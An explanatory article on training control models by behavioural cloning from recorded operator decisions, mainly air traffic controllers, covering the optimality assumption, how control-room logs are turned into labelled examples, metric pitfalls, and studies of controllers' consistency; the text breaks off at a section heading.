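# Learning control from recorded operator decisions: what follows from assuming the operators acted optimally

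## Learning to control from recorded operator decisions

Operators are trained people, such as air traffic controllers, power-grid dispatchers, drivers and intensive-care clinicians, who watch a system that changes from minute to minute and act to keep it within safe limits. Their decisions often leave a record, and researchers use these records to train models that propose or carry out actions in new situations. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, the model learns to reproduce the recorded action, which is treated as the right answer. Anyone who expects good control from a model trained this way relies on the optimality assumption, which is that the operators' recorded actions were the best available.

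### One conflict between two flights

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of conflict that trainees learn to solve at NATS, the main British air traffic control company. Flight BAW123 needs to climb, but flight AEU666 is in the way. Trainees must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. They see both flights on radar and keep paper strips that show each aircraft's characteristics and the instructions given so far.

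The controller has several options, such as letting BAW123 climb only to a level 1,000 feet below AEU666, or turning AEU666 to pass behind BAW123 and then clearing BAW123 for the full climb. Both count as sound technique for conflict resolution, which means changing a flight's course, level or speed to prevent a predicted loss of the required separation. The instructors also expect more than the minimum distances, since they teach trainees to leave the traffic so that it would stay separated even without further instructions.

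Each flight leaves a radar track, a flight plan, and perhaps a log or voice recording of the controller's instruction. Christien and Zeghal, researchers at the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, worked from tracks and flight plans. They made about 250,000 examples from 2018 traffic at the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles high-altitude flights over the Low Countries and part of Germany. Their models predicted where a flight would be in five minutes, given the traffic situation. In 72% of cases the flight carried on unchanged, so they rebalanced the data until half the examples contained a change of path or level. On those examples, the better of their two models had median errors of 1.3 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically. The vertical error is half the required separation, and Christien and Zeghal called the errors significant. Another designer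 might have trained a model to predict the instruction itself, such as a left turn of twenty degrees.

### Policies, costs and the cloning loss

The state, s, is the full situation that determines what happens next, including positions, speeds, winds and what each pilot is about to do. An observation, o, is the part of the state available to the operator or the model, which is never all of it. The operator and the model can have different observations. For example, a controller hears the pilot's voice, but a model may have only the aircraft tracks. The operator then takes an action, a. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations and the operator's actions. A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation.

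Two further terms describe what good control would be. A cost, c(s, a), is a number for the harm or expense of taking action a in state s, such as minutes of delay or kilograms of fuel. A safety constraint is a condition that the policy must satisfy whatever the cost, such as the minimum separation. The expected total cost of a policy over T steps is

J(π) = E[ c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(s_T, a_T) ]

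where E stands for the average over everything that chance may bring. The best policy, π*, has the lowest J among the policies that meet the constraint. The performance gap of any other such policy is J(π) − J(π*).

Behavioural cloning uses none of this. It pools the demonstrations into N pairs of observation and action, and it adjusts the model's internal numbers, θ, to make the following loss as small as possible:

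L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ)

The term π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to the action the operator took in example i. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and a probability of 0.2 adds about 1.61, so training raises the probability of the recorded actions. For actions on a continuous scale, such as a heading in degrees, designers often use the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values.

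The loss L does not include the cost c. Suppose the controller turned AEU666 and the model gives that turn a probability of 0.2. The example adds 1.61 to L whether the remaining 0.8 is on the equally safe level-off or on a climb through the other flight's level. The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the model chooses the operator's action, also doesn't distinguish safe disagreements from dangerous ones. So if a cloned policy achieves a low J, it is because the recorded decisions were good and the model follows them closely where a different action would raise J.

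### Early clones

The idea is about as old as trainable networks. Bernard Widrow and F. W. Smith's "Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems" (1964, according to Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow*) belongs to the work in which a simple adaptive unit learned from a teacher to balance a pole on a moving cart. Donald Michie and colleagues returned to pole balancing in 1990 with human operators as the teachers. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) gives a detailed account of a 1992 flight simulator study. Three people each flew the same plan 30 times, and the simulator logged about 90,000 control events. A program that builds decision trees turned these into if-then rules for each of four controls in each of seven stages of the flight, while hand-written code switched between stages. The best-known case in road driving is ALVINN, a small neural network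 that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) presented the first version, which learned from 1,200 simulated road images and had no human driver to copy. By 1991, according to Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the network could learn from about five minutes of a person driving at 4 miles per hour and then steer at up to 20, the van's top speed.

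These systems worked within limits. Their builders ran into nearly every problem that researchers have studied since, and worked around each one by hand.

### Four claims inside one assumption

The optimality assumption combines four claims that can fail separately. One is that the recorded action was good. Drivers and pilots make mistakes, as the early builders knew. Pomerleau replaced part of ALVINN's training set at random so that examples of wrong steering would not accumulate. Bain and Sammut report a "clean-up effect": the pilots' logs contained many spurious actions and corrections after lapses of attention, but the tree-building program pruned most of these, and the resulting autopilot flew very smoothly. This is evidence that a clone can be steadier than its teacher, but only when the teacher's errors are scattered. If every controller in a centre habitually leaves climbing flights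 too low for too long, the habit is the dominant pattern in the data, so pruning will preserve it and the model will inherit the operators' performance gap.

A separate claim is that operators choose consistently, meaning that the same situation leads to the same action across people and days. Two good operators can act differently in the same situation without either making a mistake. In the flight simulator, a pilot could hold altitude by adjusting the throttle or by making constant small elevator movements, and styles differed so much that the researchers trained a separate autopilot for each pilot. Air traffic controllers also differ from one another, and even from their own earlier solutions. A model trained on the pooled records may switch back and forth between methods or blend them into an action no operator would take. Pomerleau described a version of this problem at road forks,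 where the network could output two widely different directions at once, which made the steering oscillate.

Learning from the record also assumes that it contains what the operators knew. The flight simulator data did not fully meet this assumption. A pilot who moves the stick is responding to something that happened a second or more earlier, or to something the pilot expects, and Bain and Sammut concede that there is no way of knowing what the stimulus was. They paired each action with the state a fixed time before it and hoped that the delay was about right. In a control room, the record may omit a phone call from the neighbouring sector or a military area that is about to become active. Christien and Zeghal left military areas and weather for later work, so their models had to predict detours without some of the likely reasons for them. Hidden context is information that influenced the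 operator's action but is missing from the model's input. Where it matters, identical inputs come with different actions, and the model either treats the difference as chance or links it to some other feature that happened to go with it.

The last claim is that actions which were good in the past will remain good in the situations where the model will be used. ALVINN's driver kept to the middle of the road, so the recorded images contained no examples of how to return to it. To supply such examples, Pomerleau shifted each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right, and corrected the steering direction to match. Bain and Sammut found that a clone can fail entirely in a situation outside the range of its training data. The difference between the recorded situations and those in use is called distribution shift. New routes or heavier traffic can cause it,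 but the model's own small errors also do, and those errors can grow once the model is in control.

More data of the same kind helps with some of these failures much more than others. It averages out random slips but does little to correct a bad habit that operators share. It also doesn't add information that was never logged, such as a phone call, or examples of recoveries that skilled operators never needed to make.

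### What "best" would have to mean

Judging an action to be the best one requires a scale to measure it on. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues worked with companies and agencies that run power grids, railways and air traffic to examine the decisions made there. The settings differ a good deal, but the decisions have much the same structure. Operators have conflicting objectives and work within capacity limits under uncertain forecasts. They choose from a very large set of actions, partly discrete and partly continuous, and act either in advance or after trouble has begun. Several people share the work, which ranges from long-term planning to decisions about the next few minutes.

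| Field | What limits capacity | Typical actions | Aims that compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Thermal, voltage and stability limits of lines | Change grid connections, shift generation, limit consumption, use batteries | Relieving overloads, using renewable power, easing operators' workload |
| Railway | Train frequency and dense timetables | Change a train's speed, path or platform | Punctuality of different trains, capacity, service quality |
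| Air traffic | Controllers' workload, staffing, weather, closed airspace | Split or merge sectors, reroute flights | Safety and capacity, flexibility and predictability |

The usual way to combine such aims is a weighted sum, such as w₁ × delay + w₂ × fuel + w₃ × workload, so the best action depends on the weights. Holding BAW123 below the other flight takes one instruction now but may keep BAW123 at a less efficient level. Turning AEU666 lets BAW123 climb, but it lengthens AEU666's route and requires at least one more instruction later to put AEU666 back on course. A controller with three flights on the frequency could reasonably choose differently from one with fifteen. The record contains the choice but not the weights, so calling the choice optimal means supplying weights that the controller never stated.

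A fixed constraint can enforce the minimum separation between aircraft, but operators still have to judge how far above it to stay. Mussi and colleagues note that more aircraft in a sector, or less distance between them, can strain the controller and raise the risk of a critical event. Operators therefore trade safety against capacity even when they keep to the minimum.

Grid operators work with a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a line will overload at 15:00 and the remedy takes 20 minutes, the operator must start by 14:40, even if another half hour of study would have turned up a cheaper remedy. Operators also weigh the impact of an event against its probability, so a precaution against an overload that never came may have been right even if it looks wasteful in hindsight. Most records seem to support only the claim that the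 operator found an acceptable action with the information and time available. Behavioural cloning makes a stronger assumption when it treats that action as the single right answer.

### Why imitate at all

Imitation is appealing largely because the alternatives have drawbacks. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, observes the results and adjusts. On a live grid or in live airspace, some of those trials would cause blackouts or near-collisions. Training in a simulator avoids the danger, but the model then learns the simulator's version of the job. Carvell and colleagues argue that academic research has simplified air traffic control to suit each new technique, and that this is a major reason decision automation still seems distant after more than fifty years of work. According to Mussi and colleagues, reinforcement learning also struggles on networks of realistic size.

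Reinforcement learning also needs an explicit cost function, so the problem of choosing weights returns. Carvell and colleagues found it so hard to define metrics for good controlling that they had human instructors judge their systems. Behavioural cloning requires neither an explicit cost function nor interviews with experts about skills they may be unable to put into words. The records it needs often already exist as a by-product of operations.

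The remaining argument for imitation is that controllers may more readily accept proposals based on current practice. Christien and Zeghal chose imitation because they expected this. Their expectation is plausible, because a busy controller can probably check a familiar solution faster than an unfamiliar one. But their study concerned prediction and did not examine interaction with controllers, so it provides no evidence that controllers accept such proposals more readily.

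### How far control rooms have automated decisions in 2026

In January 2026 Carvell and colleagues wrote that no operational system automates air traffic controllers' decisions. Current tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts, and the controller decides what to do. The closest system they identified was ARGOS, a prototype for the Maastricht centre that relies on hand-designed heuristics. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* likewise says that current aids only detect conflicts, and it presents ARGOS as going further. Maastricht plans to automate the handling of routine, low-complexity flights and leave complex ones to controllers.

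The United States has moved faster on a different task. In June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) awarded a contract for two traffic-management systems, one of them named SMART, according to the FAA's *Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence* (2026). Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, reported that SMART had been introduced at several airports around Washington by September and that many experts were sceptical. SMART forecasts weather and traffic and smooths out schedules in advance. Human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, according to FLYING, and Ryan (2026), in *Duffy*, reported that the transportation secretary had promised AI would assist controllers and not replace them.

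Grid control rooms are in a comparable position. Mussi and colleagues describe engineers who still explore remedies by hand, guided by experience, and check them in simulation. There is at least one exception, GridOptions, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, the kind of company that runs a high-voltage grid. The tool presents the evidence for and against a range of options, and the engineer chooses.

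GridOptions finds its options by optimisation, not by copying past dispatchers. Carvell and colleagues tested two prototypes on NATS's trainee exercises. One follows rules drawn from interviews with experts and the other searches for efficient trajectories, so neither is a behavioural clone. The evidence on behavioural cloning in grid operation and air traffic control therefore comes mainly from research on historical data and in simulators. Driving has a longer record of cloned policies actually controlling a vehicle.

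## How control-room records become training examples

Control rooms keep tracks, flight plans and any command logs in separate files. Researchers have to pair observations with actions afterwards, guessing at several points. A bad guess produces a wrong label even if the controller acted well, and the cloning loss weights that example the same as any other.

Two projects describe in unusual detail how they turned Spanish control-room records into training examples. In *Data-driven prediction of Air Traffic Controllers reactions to resolving conflicts*, Bastas and Vouros (2022) used flights from 2017 to predict when and how a controller would act on a conflict. CODA, a European project on digital assistants for controllers, tried to forecast nearly every task that a controller performs in one sector. *ATCO Tasks prediction model* (2024), from the Technical University of Madrid (UPM), gives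 the results. Both projects relied on ATON, a system that semi-automatically detects controllers' actions from their workstation inputs and voice commands.

### Matching tracks, plans and commands

An ATON entry gives a time, a type of action and a callsign. Because an aircraft can make several flights under the same callsign, Bastas and Vouros attached a command to a track only if the callsign, departure airport and destination all matched and the command fell between the track's first and last points. They then assigned the command to the track point closest in time. The points were 5 seconds apart, so this step adds little error.

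Delays between the command and the manoeuvre matter more. *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications* separates the controller's reaction to a conflict, the pilot's response to the instruction and the time the manoeuvre takes. Wüstenbecker, Renkhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis and prediction of pilot response time to air traffic control clearances*, treat the pilot's response time as a separate source of uncertainty. Some researchers have no command log and extract manoeuvres from the tracks. *A Catalogue of Deconfliction Actions Extracted from Historical ADS-B Data* discusses this approach. If researchers date the command by the bend in the track, the label comes too late and is paired with an observation in which the two aircraft are closer together than they were when the controller decided. A model trained on such pairs will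 tend to act later than the controllers did.

Christien and Zeghal avoided this problem by predicting positions, but their label combines the controller's instruction with the pilot's response and the wind.

Gaps in the action logs can also produce incorrect training examples. For CODA, UPM had tracks and flight plans for all of 2023 but action logs for only 319 separate hours, usually one hour on a given day. On the days with a log, there were almost fifteen hours of tracks and plans for each logged hour. UPM discarded the hours without logs. If it had kept them and treated a missing log as a missing action, many real instructions would have entered the training data as "no action".

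### Rebuilding a conflict that never happened

A controller acts on a forecast. Suppose the controller expects BAW123's climb to bring it too close to AEU666, and turns AEU666 in good time. The tracks then show two flights passing at a safe distance, with no sign of a conflict. To find the conflict, a researcher has to work out what would have happened without the turn.

Bastas and Vouros did this by simulation. They measured how much course and speed changed between consecutive track points in the recorded flights, sorted the course changes and speed changes into 20 groups each, and took the median of each group. At any point, they could then extend a flight by keeping its course or applying one of the 20 median changes, and likewise for speed, which gives 21 × 21 = 441 possible continuations.

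Bastas and Vouros counted another flight as being in conflict if the two paths would cross within 20 minutes, the closest approach would come within 30 minutes at a distance below 15 nautical miles, and the current difference in altitude was less than the vertical minimum. They chose 15 miles, three times the usual separation, because controllers allow for error and often act on pairs that would have passed more than 5 miles apart.

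Both thresholds can cause good decisions to be mislabeled. The wide horizontal margin will count some pairs as conflicts that the controller had correctly judged to be safe, so the controller appears to have ignored a conflict. The altitude condition can exclude pairs that do need attention. While BAW123 is still several thousand feet below AEU666 and climbing, the pair does not count as a conflict, although a good controller would deal with it then. Bastas and Vouros excluded climbs and descents from their data, so conflicts of this kind are largely missing from it.

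The researchers removed flights where the log contained a command but the simulation found no conflict in the preceding 70 seconds. It's hard to see what else they could have done, but some of the removed commands may have been the most far-sighted, given before the researchers' threshold was met or for a reason not recorded in the tracks.

### One command for several flights

A conflict involves at least two flights, and the controller may instruct only one. In the example, the log records a turn for AEU666 but no matching command for BAW123, which was in the same conflict. A model that takes one flight at a time as input is therefore trained on two nearly mirror-image situations, one labelled "turn" and the other "do nothing". UPM lists this among the reasons its first models did poorly. The records lacked the procedures and preferences that would explain why the controller picked one flight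 over the other. Bastas and Vouros left the same question for later work.

The ambiguity grows with more flights. One change of flight level can resolve two conflicts, and a researcher who links it to the nearest aircraft will attribute it to only one of them. *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation* (2025) criticises earlier models of controllers' actions for often considering only pairs of aircraft, when managing traffic involves many interdependent flights.

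The purpose of a command is also uncertain. ATON uses a single code for slowing a flight to keep it apart from another and for slowing it to put arrivals in order, because an outside system can't easily tell which the controller intended. It has separate codes for a shortcut that saves time and a direct route given for separation or ordering, but these can also be hard to tell apart. UPM found that 48% of the flights that controllers had turned off course for separation or ordering later received a "shortcut", whereas such shortcuts made up only about 11% of all tasks, probably because the controller was putting the flight back on its route. A single planned solution then appears in the data as two unrelated decisions, the second apparently made to save fuel.

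### Labelling the moments without a command

In Bastas and Vouros's data, a typical flight has about 700 track points and one command. The remaining points need labels too, but the log doesn't show why the controller gave no command at those points. There may have been no conflict. If there was one, the controller may have missed it, decided to wait, or already instructed the other flight.

Bastas and Vouros used three labels, which they called modes:

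- no conflict detected and no command given
- a conflict detected and a command given
- a conflict detected and no command given

They interpreted the last of these as tolerance, meaning the controller knew about the conflict and was holding off. This is often right, since controllers do wait for a situation to become clearer. But the label also covers false alarms from the simulation and conflicts that the controller had solved by instructing the other aircraft.

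They then made "act" points less rare by relabeling every point in the 250 seconds before a command as "act" if the simulation had found a conflict there. This turns one positive example into up to about 50. They also kept only every sixth point of the other kinds. A flight with 1 "act" point and 699 others could end up with roughly 50 "act" points and 108 others.

There is a sensible argument for this relabelling, because the exact second of a command is partly arbitrary and another controller might have spoken a minute earlier. But it sometimes contradicts the controller's decision. If the controller spent four minutes finding out how fast BAW123 was climbing, waiting was the decision, yet the new labels mark all four minutes as time to act. The thinning also means that a model trained on these proportions will give "act" a much higher probability than controllers' real behaviour would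 justify, unless someone corrects for the change.

Reviewing a recording in full removes much of the ambiguity, but it is slow. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes such a review for violations of radio procedure at an airport near Pittsburgh. Annotators used both audio and surveillance data to review the busiest hour on each of three days, so they also checked the moments they left unmarked. They found 12 violations.

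### Predicting when and how a controller reacts

Bastas and Vouros trained a variational autoencoder on these labels. An autoencoder has two networks, an encoder that compresses its input into a short code and a decoder that works from the code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs probabilities for the code, and training draws samples from them. Here the code was the current mode, which the encoder predicted at each track point from the traffic situation and the previous mode. The decoder then used that mode and the situation to predict the action (nothing, a speed change or a direct route to a waypoint) and the flight's next changes in course and speed. Training also used the decoder's errors to adjust the encoder, which pushed it towards modes that help to predict actions. For comparison, they trained an encoder alone.

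They measured success mainly by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted actions that were real) with recall (the share of real actions that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They also used a version that allows for small timing errors, penalising an error lightly within about 20 seconds of the recorded command and almost fully beyond 70 seconds.

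On data from 668 flights across Spanish airspace, with 791 commands, the model reached an F1 of 0.956 for the "act" mode, or 0.985 with the timing allowance. F1 was much lower for the type of action, at 0.588 for speed changes and 0.656 for direct routes. Restricting the traffic to one sector at a time reduced the data to 255 flights and 344 commands, and F1 fell to 0.873 for "act" and 0.384 for direct routes.

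The high timing scores somewhat overstate the model's skill. It scored a perfect 1.000 on "no conflict", but that label comes from the same conflict detection that supplied the model's inputs, so the inputs came close to containing the answer. Every flight in the data had received at least one command, so the test could not measure how often the model would interfere with flights that need none. The published precision and recall also imply that "act" and "wait" points were about equally common in the test data. If the "wait" points removed by thinning were restored, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.87 for "act" instead of 0.98.

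A safety engineer would probably look first at the missed commands, those with no reaction from the model near them. The autoencoder missed 3.8% of commands in the wide-area test and 7.6% in the single-sector test, while the encoder alone missed 2.0% and 3.8%. The autoencoder therefore missed about twice as many commands, despite its better F1 score. Bastas and Vouros suggest that the plain encoder was less confident and switched modes more readily, which made it less likely to go through a whole conflict without reacting.

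A year later, Bastas and Vouros (2023) returned to the type of action in *Data-Driven Modeling of Air Traffic Controllers' Policy to Resolve Conflicts*. They added radar vectors, instructions to fly a particular heading, and tried neural networks, random forests and boosted trees. All the methods had difficulty. Bastas and Vouros pointed to the small number of samples and to the labels, which were probably noisy because historical data do not show the conflicts that controllers prevented. The results would be much the same if controllers had good reasons to choose differently, so they do not by themselves show how much of the difficulty came from the labels.

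### CODA's attempt to predict every task

CODA aimed to forecast a controller's workload so that a digital assistant could take over some tasks before a peak. Its models therefore had to predict routine radio contact as well as conflict resolution. UPM worked with a high-altitude sector above about 34,500 feet. The 319 logged hours contained 12,011 flights that crossed the whole sector under a controller's responsibility. ATON can record 28 types of task, but half of them never occurred. First contacts made up a third of the logged actions, and final releases to the next sector made up another third.

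For each flight and moment, UPM computed about 110 inputs, including the flight's position, its delay, its deviation from the plan, the congestion around it and the tasks the controller had already performed. The output was the number of tasks of each type in the next 20 minutes. A single model for all task types detected almost none of the rarer types. UPM then trained a separate model for each type and shortened the window to 10 minutes, using 85% of the data for training and 15% for validation.

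The table gives detection rates, the share of windows with a real task in which the model predicted one. An LSTM is a neural network for sequences, while random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees. The last two columns show how often a model predicted a task when there was none.

| Task | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost | LSTM | Transformer | False alarms, LSTM | False alarms, transformer |
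|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radio contact | 59.8% | 60.1% | 72.3% | 79.8% | 45.6% | 3.2% | 53.4% |
| Release to next sector | 85.8% | 76% | 87.9% | 81.7% | 8.4% | 2.5% | 8.6% |
| Routine level change | 39.7% | 35.9% | 56.5% | 76.2% | 10% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Shortcut to a waypoint | 33.3% | 26% | 44.5% | 70.0% | 58% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Level change for separation or ordering | 48.9% | 25.4% | 48.9% | 70.8% | 20.1% | 0.2% | 26.1% |
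| Speed change for separation or ordering | 32.6% | 18.6% | 32.6% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 0.01% | 26.1% |
| Direct route for separation or ordering | 46% | 21% | 46% | 74% | 17.1% | 0.01% | 17.9% |

Contacts and releases were mostly the easiest tasks to predict, as expected, since they follow from a flight entering or leaving the sector. The LSTM did best on almost all the others, and UPM called its results somewhat promising, but no model was good enough to use in a final system.

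Some of the figures look unreliable. The decision tree and XGBoost have identical results for all three separation tasks, including accuracy and false-alarm rates, which is unlikely for two different methods and may be a copying error. For changes of transponder code, UPM reports 100% accuracy, 0% detection and 100% false alarms for the decision tree, which cannot all be true. The results also omit turns for separation, which are among the most common ways of resolving a conflict.

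### How 99.8% accuracy can hide most of the actions

Suppose the controller acts in 100 of 10,000 windows. A model that always predicts "no action" is right 9,900 times, so its accuracy is 99% even though it finds none of the actions. A second model finds 60 of the 100 actions and raises 90 false alarms. It makes 40 + 90 = 130 errors, so its accuracy is only 98.7%. Choosing between the two by accuracy would therefore favor the first model, even though it is useless.

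CODA's decision tree for speed changes had an accuracy of 99.8%, detected 32.6% of the real tasks and had a false alarm rate of 0.03%. These figures imply that about one window in 400 contained such a task. In 100,000 windows, the tree would find about 82 of some 250 real tasks, miss 168 and raise 30 false alarms, for a total of 198 errors. A model that never predicted a speed change would make 250 errors and have almost the same accuracy, 99.75%. UPM called its overall accuracy of more than 97% somewhat misleading and said that the problem had in effect become anomaly detection.

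Behavioural cloning makes this outcome likely. Its loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If the inputs do not help to distinguish the 1% of windows with an action from the others, the model does best by giving "action" a probability of 1% everywhere. That estimate is fair, but if someone takes the most probable answer as the model's decision, the decision will always be "no action".

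A better rule would take the costs into account. If p is the probability that an action is needed, an alert is worthwhile when

p × (cost of a missed action) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the alert is justified when p exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%, so even the flat estimate of 1% would be enough. This only works if the probabilities are right and somebody is willing to state how bad each kind of error is.

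### From yes or no to probabilities

UPM's second version estimated the probability that a flight would need each type of task within the next five minutes, instead of predicting individual tasks. This suited rare tasks better. It also helped when one command applied to a situation involving several flights, since a conflict could raise the probability for both aircraft and the model would not have to predict which one the controller would instruct.

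Each estimator used only a few inputs. For a routine level change, once the flight is in radio contact, the calculation is:

P(level change in the next 5 minutes) = P(level change, given the difference between entry and exit levels) × P(it comes in the next 5 minutes, given the time left in the sector)

In UPM's simulations, the probability rose to about 0.5 after first contact for a flight that had to change level by 10,000 feet, and stayed far lower for a flight with equal entry and exit levels. For shortcuts, the estimator used the base rate of 11% until the controller had turned the flight off course, then 48%.

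UPM found nothing comparable for separation. It grouped the four relevant types of task and tested the number of flights in the sector, the closest predicted distance to other aircraft over the next 15 minutes, whether the destination was nearby, and the time until landing. None of these reliably distinguished the flights that received a command from those that did not. This is surprising for predicted distance, because separation commands are meant to keep aircraft from getting too close. The most likely explanation seems to be the labels, since half of the aircraft in these conflicts may have received no command, and many of the commands may have served to put arrivals in order. UPM used average rates for these tasks instead.

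It checked that the input distributions looked similar in different random subsets of the data, but did not test the new estimates with standard scores. The similarity suggests that the patterns were stable, not that the probabilities are correct. To check the probabilities, one would take all the flights with an estimate of, say, 20% and see whether about 20% of them received the task.

The estimates are useful for CODA's original purpose because adding them up over all flights gives the expected workload. For example, twenty flights at 5% each add up to one expected task. But the estimates are little help for training a model to propose a particular instruction to a particular flight, and UPM acknowledged that the new version could not list individual tasks.

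### Newer records with voice and context

Many of these guesses would be unnecessary if the data included what the controller said and knew. Such data are scarce, and in *Can YouTube Stream Recordings Improve Speech Recognition for Air Traffic Control?*, Wüstenbecker, Ohneiser and Kleinert (2026) attribute this to restrictions on recording and the cost of expert annotation.

*Swedish civil air traffic control dataset* (Nilsson and Unger, 2023), the largest open collection of commands in this group, does not rely on voice recordings. It covers almost 170,000 flights over 13 weeks, spread across a year to capture the seasons, and contains the controllers' clearances, flight plans as the system updated them, surveillance data and weather forecasts. Nilsson and Unger removed military and private flights and every flight that appeared in an incident report. A model trained on this collection will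 therefore have no examples from reported incidents, and its examples may include airliners avoiding military aircraft that are absent from the data.

In *V2TATC* (2026), Brusset, Petit and colleagues paired radio messages with aircraft tracks around San Francisco. They took 12 hours of audio a day from eight frequencies over four days in February, transcribed it by machine and searched the text for callsigns. They paired a message with a flight's track segment if the callsigns matched and the message fell between 60 seconds before the segment and 60 seconds after it. This produced 52,285 pairs from 962 aircraft, and they released part of the collection. They argue that voice adds information that surveillance data cannot provide, because an instruction can change a flight's heading or climb within seconds, with no sign of the change in the earlier track.

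The pairing can mislabel examples in new ways. When the transcription contained no complete callsign, the software could accept a fragment such as "two three" or just the airline's name. If two United flights were on the frequency, this may have attached an instruction to the wrong aircraft. Pilots also say their callsigns when they repeat an instruction, so a matching message may come from the pilot instead of the controller. Each track window contains nine points before the message and four after it. Training a policy on these windows requires removing the later points, because otherwise the model can infer the controller's instruction from the turn that followed. The track points are about 27 seconds apart, compared with 5 seconds in the Spanish data.

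Brusset and colleagues report that matching discarded most of the original tracks and skewed the rest towards commercial flights in busy, controlled airspace. A small airport with poor radio reception would contribute few examples, however good its controllers were.

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) uses ground-control messages from Singapore's Changi Airport in March 2025, which a licensed controller and a commercial pilot helped to review. Unlike the other collections, this one grades messages by the risk of the action involved, with 480 high, 261 medium and 259 low. The messages concern taxiing aircraft, so they don't help with conflicts in the air. But the grades would let a designer count a missed high-risk instruction more heavily than a missed greeting.

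## How consistent and how good expert operators' decisions are

Only some of the variation between controllers, or in one controller's choices over time, is evidence against the optimality assumption. Let C(s, a) be the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. A recorded action satisfies the assumption if no other safe action in that state has a lower C.

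| Source of variation | Example with BAW123 and AEU666 | If the same situation came back | Against the optimality assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The controller turns AEU666 too little and has to turn it again | Probably a better action | Yes |
| Random variation | The controller turns AEU666 one day and holds BAW123 down the next, for no reason in the traffic | Possibly a different action | Only if one action costs more |
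| Personal style | One controller always holds the climb, and a colleague always turns the other flight | The same action from the same person | Only if the style costs more |
| Equally good options | Both solutions are safe and cost the same | Either action | No, but there is no single right answer |
| Different circumstances | The controller holds BAW123 down because fifteen other flights need attention | The same action, if the other flights are there too | No |

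The rows overlap, since a controller can choose between equally good options by habit or on a whim. A log with only one decision per situation isn't enough to tell the rows apart. Researchers have to show the operator the same situation again, preferably without the operator recognizing it. Real traffic doesn't repeat exactly, so the best evidence comes from simulators.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

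Researchers in MUFASA, a project within the European programme to modernise air traffic management, wanted to know whether controllers would accept advice from a machine that solved conflicts just as the controllers did. The project did not set out to measure consistency. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes how the researchers simulated such a machine using the controllers' own recorded solutions.

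Sixteen participants from the Shannon control centre in Ireland, most of them working controllers, first solved short traffic scenarios by hand. Each of the four basic scenarios contained one conflict between two flights and appeared four times, rotated and with renamed exit points so that participants would not recognise it. Some weeks later, they saw the scenarios again with suggestions they believed came from an automated adviser. Half of the suggestions were the participant's own earlier solutions, and the other half were a colleague's different solutions to the same conflicts. Participants had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion.

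The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance* reports that they rejected 61 of 256 of their own solutions, or 23.8%. Westin gives 64 of 256, which fits the reported total of 337 acceptances in 512 advisories. On either count, the controllers rejected about a quarter of their own solutions, and they said afterwards that they had not recognised them.

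Controllers could have rejected a replay for reasons other than inconsistency. They had been briefed that an advisory would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged to look for solutions they preferred. Some may therefore have rejected a replay that they thought would work because they saw a better solution. They had also had more practice by then, and some may have distrusted advice from a machine. Some replays were not exact either, because the researchers had averaged them from several of the controller's solutions.

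The gap between 75.0% and 56.6% is easier to interpret. Each colleague's solution was also some controller's own, so the two sets of advice should have been of similar quality. Controllers still preferred their own solutions, which suggests that personal style lasts at least a few weeks.

### Looking for the reason

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three factors that might affect acceptance of automated advice: distrust of its source, a display that made it hard to understand, and inconsistency. Their 14 Swedish participants were nine trainees and five experienced controllers.

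To test whether they distrusted machine advice, the experienced controllers were told in some runs that the advice came from a colleague and in others that it came from a machine. They rejected only 1 of 20 advisories, so acceptance could hardly differ between the two sources. They rated the supposedly human solutions as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. Some also admitted to accepting advice they disagreed with, so acceptance is a poor sign of agreement.

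The trainees tried two versions of the display, one showing more about where the other aircraft were. They preferred the richer version but did not accept more of the advice when using it. They accepted 77.8% of their own solutions (14 of 18) and 66.7% of their colleagues' (12 of 18). A difference of two advisories is far too small to confirm the original result or cast doubt on it.

The remaining explanation was inconsistency, and the participants' manual solutions varied enough for Westin and colleagues to conclude that it could have caused the rejections in the first experiment. But they also suggested that the first experiment might have described the controllers' styles wrongly. If a controller's rule is to turn one aircraft behind the other, but the researchers recorded it as "turns aircraft A to the right", the replay may look unfamiliar to the controller even though they have followed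 the same rule all along.

### One disguised conflict, four times

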